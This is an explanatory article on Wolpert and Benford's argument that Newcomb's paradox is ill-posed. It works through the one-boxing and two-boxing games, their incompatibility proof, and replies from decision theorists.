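# Wolpert and Benford's "The Lesson of Newcomb's Paradox": the claim that the problem is ill-posed

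## Newcomb's problem and the paper's place in the debate

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A player may take one box or two, after a predictor has forecast the choice and used the forecast to decide what to put in one of the boxes. Two familiar rules of rational choice lead to opposite decisions, and philosophers have debated since 1969 which rule to give up. In "The Lesson of Newcomb's Paradox" (Synthese, 2013), the physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that neither rule has to be given up, because the usual wording describes two different games at once.

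### The problem

Box A holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. The player can take box B alone, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both boxes, which they call two-boxing. Before the player chooses, the predictor forecasts the choice. If the forecast is one-boxing, the predictor puts the million in box B; if the forecast is two-boxing, box B stays empty. The player knows these rules but not the forecast, and the predictor cannot touch the boxes afterwards. That leaves four possible payoffs:

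| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes B only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes A and B** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of the problem differ in how accurate the predictor is. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first published it, required only that the player be almost certain the prediction is correct. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, start from a perfectly accurate algorithm, which they suppose determinism makes possible, and call the predictor W, for "Wise being". Some philosophers object that a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine, because the future choice would cause the past prediction. Wolpert and Benford point out that this objection does not defeat Nozick's version, which needs only a highly accurate predictor.

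Nozick also added a rule that box B stays empty if the predictor foresees that the player will consciously randomise, for example by flipping a coin. Wolpert and Benford leave this rule out of their statement of the problem. The omission matters because the players in their analysis choose probabilities and not just acts.

### Two principles in conflict

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the contents of box B are already settled when the player chooses. If the million is in box B, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only box B pays $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking only box B pays nothing. The two-boxer ends up $1,000 ahead in either case. Game theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, and under the dominance principle a player should never pick a dominated option.

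The argument for one-boxing is based on the probability of each column given the player's choice. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate this for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, counting each dollar as one unit of value. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. With these payoffs, and a predictor equally accurate about both kinds of player, one-boxing has the higher expected utility at any accuracy above 50.05%.

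Nozick set these two arguments against each other in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" (1969). He had heard the problem in 1963 from the physicist Martin Kruskal, a friend of its inventor, William Newcomb. Each principle looks hard to deny on its own, so the case is interesting as a way to find out where one of them stops applying.

Dominance reasoning has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He wrongly treats the result as fixed, when studying makes passing more likely. Whether one option dominates can also depend on how the table's columns are defined. Schmidtz and Wright relabel the columns of Newcomb's problem "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first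 column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither choice dominates.

A natural repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the probability of each column is the same whichever act the player picks. This would favour one-boxing, because the forecast is correlated with the choice. Nozick thought it went too far, and Schmidtz and Wright retell the case he used against it. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The gene for the disease also disposes its carriers to academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but reasons that if he becomes an athlete he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick found this wild, because nothing Joe does now can change who his father is, so the correlation between career and disease, though real, gives him no reason to choose athletics.

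The example has a weakness, which Nozick conceded in a note. Joe should already be able to learn as much about his genes from his preference for academic life as from his choice, so it is unclear what further evidence the choice provides. Even so, the case shows that an act can make an outcome more probable, by being evidence for it, without helping to cause it.

### EDT, CDT and the divided vote

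Two theories grew out of this distinction. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, treating the act itself as evidence about the state of the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects have the best expected value and ignores what the act merely indicates.

EDT recommends one-boxing, based on the 90% calculation above. Under CDT, the player assigns some probability q to the million being in box B, and q is the same for both acts because neither can change a forecast already made. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The two principles agree again, this time on two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this solution goes back to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper made it public in 1978.

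One-boxers reply that people who reason their way to one box end up with more money. Defenders of CDT agree but deny that this proves anything. In their view, Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality, and a one-boxer who finds the million could still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Nozick wrote in 1969 that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with many on each side thinking the other side silly. Philosophers are still split. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views across 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of the 1,071 who answered the Newcomb question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% toward one, and 30.81% gave some other response. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the figures total slightly more than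 100%.) The other 714, 40% of the sample, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

Specialists are much less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of decision theorists choose two boxes and 21% choose one. The group had only 48 people, so the percentages are rough, but the lean toward two-boxing is clear. Most specialists therefore think the problem has an answer. Wolpert and Benford claim that it has none until more is specified, which challenges two-boxers as much as one-boxers.

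### Joint distributions and Bayes nets

The paper needs only a little probability theory. Wolpert and Benford write y for the player's actual choice and g for the predictor's forecast (g as in "guess" is an easy way to remember it). A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a player one-boxes with probability 0.6 and that the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice:

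| | g: one-boxing | g: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y: one-boxing** | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| **y: two-boxing** | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

This player's expected payoff is $580,400, found by multiplying each of the four inner numbers by its payoff and adding the results. Once the joint distribution is known, the expected payoff follows by arithmetic, so there is nothing left to dispute about it.

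A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of a one-boxing forecast given that the player one-boxes, written P(g | y), is 0.54 divided by the row total of 0.60, which is 0.9. The probability that the player one-boxes given a one-boxing forecast, P(y | g), is 0.54 divided by the column total of 0.58, or about 0.93. "The predictor is right 90% of the time" could refer to either probability, and Schmidtz and Wright note that Isaac Levi proved in 1975 that one reading does not entail the other. The usual treatment of Newcomb's problem takes the first reading, where the probability of the forecast is conditional on the choice.

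If choice and forecast were independent, so that knowing one did not help you predict the other, each inner number would be the product of its row and column totals. The top left entry would then be 0.60 × 0.58, or about 0.35. It is 0.54 because choice and forecast are correlated, and that correlation is what it means here for the predictor to be good.

A Bayes net is a graph with arrows that writes a joint distribution as a product, with one conditional probability for each variable. (A variable with no arrow pointing at it simply gets its ordinary probability.) With two variables there are two ways to do it:

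- P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y), with an arrow from choice to forecast
- P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g), with an arrow from forecast to choice

For the top left entry, the first product is 0.60 × 0.90 and the second is 0.58 × 0.93, and both round to 0.54. Any joint distribution over two variables can be factored both ways, so the direction of the arrow does not by itself show which variable came first or which caused the other. Some theorists give the arrows a causal meaning, so that changing the variable at the tail from outside would change the one at the head. Wolpert and Benford maintain that they can do without this. They instead add control, in the sense that each player in a game sets one factor in the product and must accept the factor the other player sets. On their account, the disagreement is really about who sets which factor.

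### The authors and the versions of the paper

Wolpert was working at NASA's Ames Research Center when he and Benford wrote the first version, and later became a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. He came to the problem from research on the limits of prediction, including a 2008 proof that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. As Wolpert and Benford say, that theorem does not settle Newcomb's problem, but they reuse the extension of game theory on which its proof relied. In ordinary game theory, every combination of the players' strategies gives a legitimate joint distribution, but in an extended game some combinations may be mathematically impossible.

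Benford, of the University of California, Irvine, published several papers with Newcomb. In one, from 1970, they argued that no reinterpretation of a time machine built on tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light, could avoid the paradoxes of time travel. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb devised the box problem to test his own ideas and often discussed it with Benford, but never wrote it up for publication. Benford recalls Newcomb saying that he would take only box B, because "why fight a God-like being?", though inventing the problem gives Newcomb's choice no special authority.

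The paper went through several versions. A preprint dated 26 February 2010 is titled "What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?", and a longer one followed under the same title. The longer preprint, Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2014), adds a general account of extended games and examines three ways of merging the one-boxer's game with the two-boxer's, where the earlier preprint examined one. The file is dated March 2014, but the Synthese article cites the longer preprint as a work of 2010, so the date is probably when the file was later compiled. The Santa Fe Institute issued a working paper under the final title, numbered 11-08-032, and the article is on pages 1637 to 1646 of Synthese, volume 190.

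The versions differ in tone and somewhat in emphasis. In the preprint abstracts, Wolpert and Benford say they prove that two Bayes nets are incompatible, and they attribute the apparent clash of principles to being "sloppy". The working paper's abstract, by Benford and Wolpert, is milder and does not mention Bayes nets. It attributes the conflicting recommendations to "different probabilistic structures relating your choice and the algorithm's prediction", and the published abstract uses the same words. The published abstract also presents the predictor as an antagonist who fills the boxes in a way that "guarantees that you made the wrong choice". This is an overstatement, since a two-boxer who finds box B empty has still done better than one-boxing would have done with the same boxes. The closest phrase to "ill-posed" is in the preprints, where Wolpert and Benford write that Newcomb's question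 is "not properly posed".

Wolpert and Benford argue that the one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, and the two-boxer, whom they call Realist, each reason correctly about a different game. The two make different assumptions about which probabilities the player controls and which the predictor controls. Wolpert and Benford conclude that no single game can satisfy both sets of assumptions, so Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies the game, and then it has exactly one.

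## The two games and the proof that they cannot be combined

Decision theorists usually have the player pick an act. In Wolpert and Benford's analysis, the player and the predictor each pick a probability distribution instead, called a strategy. The player might one-box for certain, two-box for certain, or toss a coin to decide. A strategy that gives both acts some chance, like the coin toss, is a mixed strategy. The player one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability q, which is also the probability that box B holds the million. Wolpert and Benford treat each extra dollar as worth the same to the player, so the best strategy is the one with the highest expected payoff.

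### Fearful's game

Fearful factors the joint distribution as P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y). The player sets P(y), which is determined by the single number p. The predictor sets P(g | y), which is determined by two numbers, how often it is right when the player one-boxes and how often it is right when the player two-boxes. Fearful takes the statement that the predictor's algorithm is perfectly accurate to mean that the predictor has set both numbers to 1 and the player cannot change them.

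Against a perfect predictor, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000. The expected payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p

This rises with p, so the best strategy is p = 1, which means one-boxing for certain. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about either act, the payoff becomes 900,000p + 101,000(1 − p), or 101,000 + 799,000p, and p = 1 is still best. (Setting p = 0.6 gives the $580,400 of the earlier example.)

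Two-boxing does not dominate in this game, because the predictor's strategies are levels of accuracy rather than forecasts, and two-boxing does not do better against all of them. One-boxing pays $999,000 more against a predictor who is always right, while two-boxing pays $1,001,000 more against one who is always wrong. Schmidtz and Wright got the same pattern when they relabelled the columns of the payoff table.

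### Realist's game

Realist factors the distribution the other way, as P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g). The predictor sets P(g), which is the single number q, and the player sets P(y | g). In general, P(y | g) takes two numbers, one for each forecast. But Realist doesn't know the forecast, so Realist picks one distribution, h(y), for both forecasts. Realist takes choosing freely after the predictor has finished to mean this. The joint distribution is then h(y) × P(g), which makes choice and forecast independent.

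The expected payoff works out as

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

The first term is the average content of box B, which the player cannot affect. The second is the average amount taken from box A, which is largest when p = 0. The best strategy is therefore to two-box for certain, which pays 1,000 + 1,000,000q. Two-boxing dominates here because it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q.

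In Realist's game, maximising expected utility and the dominance principle both lead to two-boxing. In Fearful's game, maximising expected utility leads to one-boxing and the dominance principle does not apply. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the principles never conflict within a single game. The principles appear to conflict only when someone applies the dominance argument from Realist's game to Fearful's.

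The games differ in who sets which factor and in Realist's assumption that choice and forecast are independent. The order of the factors doesn't distinguish them, since any joint distribution factors both ways. In the earlier example, with p = 0.6 and a 90% predictor, the player one-boxes with probability 0.93 after a one-boxing forecast and only 0.14 after a two-boxing one. Realist would reject this, because h(y) has to be the same after either forecast. Fearful's game has three adjustable numbers, enough to produce any joint distribution of choice and forecast, while Realist's has two and can produce only the distributions in which choice and forecast are independent.

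### Extended games

Wolpert and Benford use Wolpert's extended games to find out whether anyone could play both games at once. In an extended game, a player's strategy is the set of all joint distributions that fit what the player has decided. Once everyone has picked a strategy, only the distributions in every chosen set remain. Wolpert and Benford call a game proper if every combination of strategies leaves exactly one distribution. The game is over-played if some combination leaves none. It is under-played if some combination leaves more than one, and its outcome is then not well defined.

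Wolpert and Benford illustrate a proper game with matching pennies, in which two players, Row and Col, each independently show a 0 or a 1. Row wins if the two match and Col wins if they differ. Suppose Row decides to show a 1 with probability 0.7 and Col with probability 0.4. Row's decision rules out every distribution that gives Row's number a different probability, and Col's decision does the same for Col's number. That leaves one distribution, in which the probability that both show a 1 is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Any other pair of probabilities also leaves exactly one distribution, so the game is proper, as are all the games of conventional game theory.

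Wolpert and Benford make a small slip in describing Row's strategy as all the distributions with a given probability for Row's number. Under that description, the two players' strategies don't determine a single joint distribution. If both players choose 0.5, for example, their numbers could always match or never match. The formula in the paper leaves only one distribution because it also requires the two numbers to be independent, an assumption the modeller has to add even in this simple game.

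In an over-played game, one player's strategy can make another player's strategy impossible. Describing such a game and also letting every player choose freely is therefore contradictory. Wolpert and Benford think many paradoxes about human choice come from such descriptions, and they set out to show that Newcomb's problem is one of these paradoxes.

### Three ways of merging the games

The player's strategies can come from Fearful's game or from Realist's, and so can the predictor's. That gives four pairings:

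| | Predictor sets its accuracy (Fearful) | Predictor sets q (Realist) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player sets P(y) (Fearful)** | Fearful's game | Realist's game again |
| **Player sets h(y) (Realist)** | Over-played | Realist's game |

One way to combine the games gives the player the strategies from Fearful's game and the predictor those from Realist's. Each of the predictor's strategies already requires the choice y and the forecast g to be independent, so the joint distribution can only be P(y) × P(g), which is Realist's game.

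Another pairing gives the player Realist's strategies and the predictor Fearful's. Of the four pairings, this one looks most like Newcomb's story, in which the player chooses freely and the predictor's skill is fixed. But it is over-played. Wolpert and Benford give the example of a player who two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast. A one-boxing forecast for this player will be wrong three times in four, and a two-boxing forecast will be wrong one time in four, so no joint distribution combines that behaviour with a perfect predictor. Wolpert and Benford point out that a player with Realist's kind of freedom can change how accurate the predictor is.

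The merger that Wolpert and Benford consider most natural lets each side use any strategy from either game. All four pairings are then possible, including the over-played one, which is enough to make the whole game over-played. They reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Against a perfect predictor, a player who is sure to one-box makes q equal to 1, and a player who is sure to two-box makes it 0. The player's strategy therefore sets q, but in Realist the predictor is supposed to set it.

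That argument applies to players who never randomise, so it is broader than the 3/4 example. But it works only if the predictor can control q separately from its accuracy. A predictor whose forecasts track the player cannot do this, because how often it forecasts one-boxing depends on the kind of player it faces.

### The proof for an imperfect predictor

One might suspect that the trouble comes from assuming a perfect predictor. Wolpert and Benford's appendix rules this out. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α about either act, where α is more than 1/2 and at most 1. The joint distribution is then:

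| | g: one-boxing | g: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **y: one-boxing** | αp | (1 − α)p |
| **y: two-boxing** | (1 − α)(1 − p) | α(1 − p) |

In a two-by-two table, choice and forecast are independent exactly when the top left entry times the bottom right equals the top right times the bottom left. Here that means

α²p(1 − p) = (1 − α)²p(1 − p)

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, we can divide both sides by p(1 − p), which leaves α² = (1 − α)². The only solution is α = 1/2, which means the predictor is no better than chance. For any better predictor, the equation holds only if p is 0 or 1. Only two of the strategies Realist wanted available are therefore compatible with the predictor's accuracy: choosing B with certainty and choosing both boxes with certainty.

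If α = 0.9 and the player decides by a fair coin, the entries of the table are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. The coin then comes up "one box" 90% of the time given a one-boxing forecast, but only 10% of the time given a two-boxing forecast. In Realist, the probability must be 50% in both cases. If the coin is independent of the forecast, the predictor will be right half the time, whatever q is. A predictor with guaranteed accuracy above chance is therefore incompatible with a player who has a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee.

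### The two strategies that survive

The main weakness of the appendix proof is that it excludes only mixed strategies. Newcomb asked whether to take one box or two, and the proof rules out neither. Wolpert and Benford grant in a footnote that choosing B with certainty is the better of the two, since it pays $1,000,000 against a perfect predictor, and that the best response in this merged game is therefore the same as Fearful's. The same holds at α = 0.9.

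A one-boxer can build on this by restricting the player to the two certain strategies and holding the predictor's accuracy fixed. Each combination of strategies then leaves exactly one joint distribution, so the game is proper by Wolpert and Benford's own definition, and its answer is to one-box. Nozick's version of the problem comes close to imposing this restriction, because its rules leave box B empty for anyone who consciously randomises. A player whom the predictor catches flipping a coin can expect less than $1,000, so nobody who understood the rule would want to try it.

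Wolpert and Benford answer that the player and the predictor are then no longer independent. Realist claimed the freedom to choose any distribution, but the predictor's accuracy has ruled out all but two. Even between those two, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing changes q from 0.1 to 0.9, although the predictor alone was supposed to set q. Neither side can set its distribution without possibly affecting the other's, and Wolpert and Benford call the two "inextricably coupled".

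This shows that the restricted game is not Realist's game as Wolpert and Benford define it. It is less convincing as a claim about Newcomb's problem, because a two-boxer may need to assume only that the choice doesn't cause the forecast, and can agree that one-boxers find the million more often.

There is also a way to allow mixed strategies without any contradiction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from 2005, imagined a predictor who knows the player's probabilities but not how the coin will land. If the player one-boxes with probability p, this predictor puts the million in box B with the same probability p. Setting q = p in the formula for Realist's game gives

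1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

That equals the payoff against a perfect predictor in Fearful's game, which is highest at p = 1. Aaronson told a commenter that the predictor can't predict the coin flip with 100% accuracy but doesn't need to.

In this model the coin is independent of the forecast, as Realist wanted, and the player may use any mixture. The predictor is always right about players who don't randomise, and right half the time about a player who flips a fair coin. The game differs from Fearful's because the accuracy depends on the player's strategy, and from Realist's because q also depends on it. It is still a proper game, because every strategy the player could choose leads to exactly one joint distribution. Wolpert and Benford say there are only two ways to formalise Newcomb's scenario, but Aaronson's predictor seems to be a third. Their three mergers recombine the strategies of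 the original two games, neither of which included a predictor who responds to the player's probabilities.

### Accuracy and payoffs

Wolpert and Benford say that the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are irrelevant, though much earlier work had focused on accuracy. They call the stipulation of perfect prediction "a red herring". Both claims are true of the incompatibility between the two games, since the algebra works for any α above 1/2 and includes no dollar amounts.

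The best choice in Fearful's game does depend on both. With accuracy α, the expected payoffs there are:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000α
- two-boxing: 1,000α + 1,001,000(1 − α) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000α

One-boxing is better when 2,000,000α is more than 1,001,000, or when α is above 0.5005. Wolpert and Benford themselves say that Fearful's conclusion follows provided the algorithm is accurate enough. If α is 0.5003, one-boxing is worth $500,300 and two-boxing $500,700, so Fearful should two-box, just like Realist. There is then no paradox, even though the two games are still incompatible by the appendix proof. Incompatibility alone is therefore not enough to produce Newcomb's problem.

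Lewis (1979) worked out a more general form of the threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two conceptions of rationality disagree when the average of the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers is above (1 + r)/2, even if the two accuracies are very unequal. For example, a predictor who is right about 99% of one-boxers and only 2% of two-boxers has an average accuracy of 0.505, and one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $990,000 compared with $981,000.

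A mixed strategy can never reach the threshold in Realist's game. If choice and forecast are independent, the predictor is right about one-boxing with probability q and about two-boxing with probability 1 − q, so its average accuracy is exactly 1/2, which is below the threshold.

Lewis agreed that the predictor need not be extremely reliable, because the disagreement arises even when it is barely better than chance. (Lewis himself would take both boxes however reliable the predictor was.) But the disagreement still requires reliability above some threshold, and Lewis noted that if people tend to choose at random, reliability may fall below it, in which case everyone should take both boxes. For Lewis, a randomising player makes the predictor less accurate and the problem less interesting, but creates no contradiction, because he never fixed the predictor's accuracy in advance.

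Changing the amounts can also remove the disagreement. If box A holds $900,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.95. Against a 90% predictor, Fearful then expects $1,000,000 from two-boxing and $900,000 from one-boxing, and so takes both boxes, as Realist does.

The predictor's aims also matter. Wolpert and Benford mention that much of the literature treats the predictor as an antagonist, for example one who gains whatever the player loses. If such a predictor could freely choose P(g | y) in Fearful's game, it would always predict two-boxing and leave box B empty. The player would then do best to take both boxes and keep the $1,000. Fearful's argument for one-boxing therefore works only if the predictor wants to be right, or at least cannot choose how accurate it is.

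In a footnote to the 2010 preprint, Wolpert and Benford consider a player who may first choose which game to play. Against a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000 and Realist's is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000q, so Realist's is better only if q is above 0.999. For lower values, they write that the player should choose Fearful's game and then take both boxes. This must be a misprint for taking only B, since taking both boxes in that game would pay $1,000. The payoffs determine the 0.999 cut-off, but Newcomb's question doesn't specify q.

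## Replies from decision theorists

Few decision theorists have responded to Wolpert and Benford directly, and most of the relevant work is about Newcomb's problem in general. The fullest direct response is Li and Zenker's *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, which also appeared in Synthese. Li and Zenker agree with Wolpert and Benford that one-boxers and two-boxers factor the joint distribution differently, and that each factorisation has its own best choice. They add that the missing information is causal, and that supplying it removes the dilemma. In their abstract, quoted in *New publication in Synthese* by ICFO, a Warsaw research centre, they also say they offer "a crucial correction" to the original proof.

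### Li and Zenker's version of the proof

In the notation used so far, with y for the choice and g for the forecast, their derivation has five steps:

1. Both factorisations describe the same joint distribution, so P(y) × P(g | y) = P(g) × P(y | g).
2. It follows that P(g | y) = P(g) exactly when P(y | g) = P(y). If the choice tells you nothing about the forecast, the forecast tells you nothing about the choice.
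3. Two-boxers hold that the choice is causally independent of the forecast, which Li and Zenker write as P(y | g) = P(y).
4. One-boxers hold that the forecast is very accurate, which Li and Zenker write as P(g | y) ≠ P(g).
5. By step 2, the one-boxers' assumption implies P(y | g) ≠ P(y), which contradicts the two-boxers' assumption.

The main text doesn't identify which line of the original proof was wrong, so readers have to work out the correction by comparing the two proofs. Wolpert and Benford assumed that the predictor was equally accurate about both acts and solved for that accuracy. Li and Zenker use only the symmetry of independence, so their argument also covers a predictor who is better at spotting one kind of player. They also redraw the two-boxer's graph, removing the arrow from forecast to choice and adding one from forecast to payoff. But Wolpert and Benford had already noted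 in their 2010 preprint that no arrow connects choice and forecast in Realist's game.

The new derivation also leaves out a necessary exception for players who are certain what they will choose. Suppose a player is certain to one-box and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The probability of a one-boxing forecast is then 0.9, and it is still 0.9 given that the player one-boxes. The forecast is accurate, but P(g | y) = P(g), so step 4 fails. The original appendix allowed for this by showing that the two certain strategies remain possible. Li and Zenker don't state the exception, even though they recommend one-boxing for certain in the one-boxer's game. Their proof is simpler and in one way more general, but it doesn't repair a mistake in the original.

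(Anyone who reads the paper should watch its labels. Li and Zenker start and finish by linking one-boxing to expected utility and two-boxing to dominance, which is the usual way round, but they swap the two principles when they introduce the factorisations.)

### Causal and probabilistic independence

Step 3 is the weak point. Two-boxers need only causal independence, meaning that the choice has no effect on the forecast. But the equation P(y | g) = P(y) expresses probabilistic independence, a much stronger claim. The choice and the forecast could be correlated through a common cause, as career and disease are in Nozick's story of Joe.

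Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, describe Newcomb's problem with a predictor who interviews each contestant and is right 99% of the time. A contestant's psychological make-up leads to both the choice and, through the interview, the forecast.

Suppose, for example, that half of all players are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, and that everyone acts on their disposition. The predictor reads each disposition correctly 99% of the time. There are then two ways to calculate what an act is worth.

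Conditioning on an act means considering only the players who perform it. Among one-boxers, 99% find the million, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Among two-boxers, 1% find it, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

Intervening on an act means imagining that something from outside sets it, while the player's disposition and everything else earlier stay the same. The million is in box B for half of all players, and changing their choice at the last moment doesn't alter that. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 on average, and two-boxing $501,000.

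| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning on the act** | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **Intervening on the act** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT recommends one box because it conditions on the choice, while CDT recommends two because it intervenes on it. The two theories disagree even though the example specifies the causes, the probabilities and the payoffs. This is a serious problem for the claim that specifying the game gives Newcomb's question a unique answer. It is also a problem for Li and Zenker, because the example contains the causal information that they thought would remove the dilemma.

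### What Wolpert and Benford could say in reply

Wolpert and Benford could answer that the example doesn't specify a game, because it leaves out what the player controls. It is Fearful's game if the player sets P(y) and the predictor stays 99% accurate, and Realist's if the player sets the act and the chance of finding the million stays at 50%. On this view, conditioning and intervening belong to different games. They could add that, by their proof, a two-boxer who claims Realist's freedom has to give up the assumption that the predictor is 99% accurate.

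This works against a two-boxer who makes that claim, but defenders of CDT don't have to make it. They can accept that real players act on their dispositions and use the imagined intervention only to work out what an act would cause. The 99% describes what players actually do, and the 50% describes what would happen if someone changed the act and nothing before it. Both can be true in the same causal model, so the proof of incompatibility doesn't apply to their view.

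Another problem with the reply is that if conditioning and intervening count as separate games, asking which game the player is in amounts to asking whether to follow EDT or CDT. Adding detail to Newcomb's story won't settle that question, because defenders of the two theories can agree on every detail.

Viger and colleagues show that accepting a common cause doesn't commit anyone to taking both boxes. They grant that two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more at any fixed probability of finding the million, but deny that a player should treat the probability as fixed. They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The ball has already left by then, but a golfer who plans to stop swinging at contact will hit bad shots. In their view, a rational player's interview and later choice are also a single process, so a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would not have found $1,001,000.

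The golf analogy better explains why someone should want to be a one-boxer before the interview. A golfer who plans to stop early swings differently before contact, so the plan affects the shot. If a player doesn't think of taking both boxes until after the interview, that thought hasn't affected the forecast in that way. Viger and colleagues would say that the predictor's success shows that such changes of mind are rare or foreseeable. That is true of players in general, but it doesn't show that changing the act would change what is in the box.

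EDT might also come to agree with CDT. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies models of deliberation in which players can break the correlation between act and state by examining their own beliefs and desires. Suppose that a few players in the example act out of character and that one player knows her disposition is to one-box. The chance that she finds the million is 99% whatever she does, so EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000. Huttegger argues that proper deliberation can lead to this kind of agreement between the theories, though he calls the proposal modest. In the example, EDT and CDT therefore disagree only for players who still learn something new about themselves from their choice.

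### Causality and the order of events

Wolpert and Benford say that their resolution doesn't need the concept of causality, which they call controversial. This is true of the algebra, which uses only probabilities and payoffs, but it is harder to accept for the step from Newcomb's story to the algebra. They write that Fearful's predictor has "the power to set" P(g | y) and that nothing the player does can affect it. These claims are about what depends on what, and it is hard to see how to check them against the story without asking about causes.

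In two footnotes, Wolpert and Benford relate their games to causation. They write that, in the language of causal nets, Fearful's choice "causally influences" the forecast. Describing this in ordinary game theory would take a two-stage game in which the player moves first and the predictor responds, and they point out that Newcomb's story rules this out. They say that Realist's game, where choice and forecast are causally independent, fits the ordinary one-stage payoff table. They take this as a reason to use extended games, but a two-boxer could just as well take it as a reason to think that only Realist has described the causal order correctly.

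Wolpert and Benford also claim that the paradox is the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. Their analysis has no variable for time, so the predictor could use evidence gathered later or even watch the player choose. In this version, Fearful worries that the predictor will observe the choice accurately, while Realist assumes that the player can hide it completely, leaving the predictor to guess. They think this version makes the difference between the two assumptions much starker.

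The incompatibility proof still holds if the player chooses before the predictor fills box B, but EDT and CDT may no longer disagree. Suppose the predictor watches the player choose, sees the choice correctly 99% of the time and only then fills the box. The choice now affects what goes into the box, so intervening on it gives the same expected payoffs as conditioning on it: $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. CDT therefore recommends one box, as EDT does.

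The difference, however, depends on whether the choice affects the box's contents, not on the order in time. If the predictor fills the box after the choice but looks only at a recording of the earlier interview, the choice has no effect on the contents, and CDT again recommends taking two boxes. Wolpert and Benford are right that moving the prediction need not change anything, but their formalism cannot represent the choice's effect on the box separately from the correlation between the two.

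### Earlier claims that the problem is ambiguous

Isaac Levi argued that Newcomb's problem is badly specified long before Wolpert and Benford did, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted as Levi 1978). He pointed out that the accuracy of forecasts given choices differs from the accuracy of choices given forecasts, and this difference can change the answer even for a follower of EDT.

For example, suppose that 90% of one-boxing forecasts and 90% of two-boxing forecasts are right, but that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for only one player in 10,000. About 10% of players will one-box, and nearly all of them will find box B empty. One-boxers will receive about $899 on average, and two-boxers about $1,011. EDT therefore favors taking both boxes, even though the predictor is right 90% of the time in this sense. But this ambiguity is easy to remove, because most versions of the problem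 specify or imply that the predictor is accurate about each kind of player.

J. L. Mackie, in "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation" (1977), asked why the predictor is so successful. If a hidden trapdoor removes the million whenever the player reaches for both boxes, the player should take only one. The same is true if the future can affect the past, or if the game is repeated and the predictor learns from earlier rounds. If the past successes were luck, the player should take both. If the predictor hypnotises players into doing what it forecast, two-boxing would be better, but the player may not be free to do it. Mackie's cases support the view that the story is incomplete, but he completes it by specifying causes. Several of his cases also change the problem, since Newcomb's predictor has no trapdoor and can't touch the boxes after the prediction is made.

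Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, claim more radically that nobody can finish describing the problem, so no extra detail will help. A player who sees the boxes but knows nothing about a predictor should take both. To face Newcomb's problem, the player must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take. Anyone describing this belief fully must specify the circumstances in which the player will choose. Those circumstances include the same belief, which must then be described in turn. They conclude that a full description would be infinitely long and that no one can understand it.

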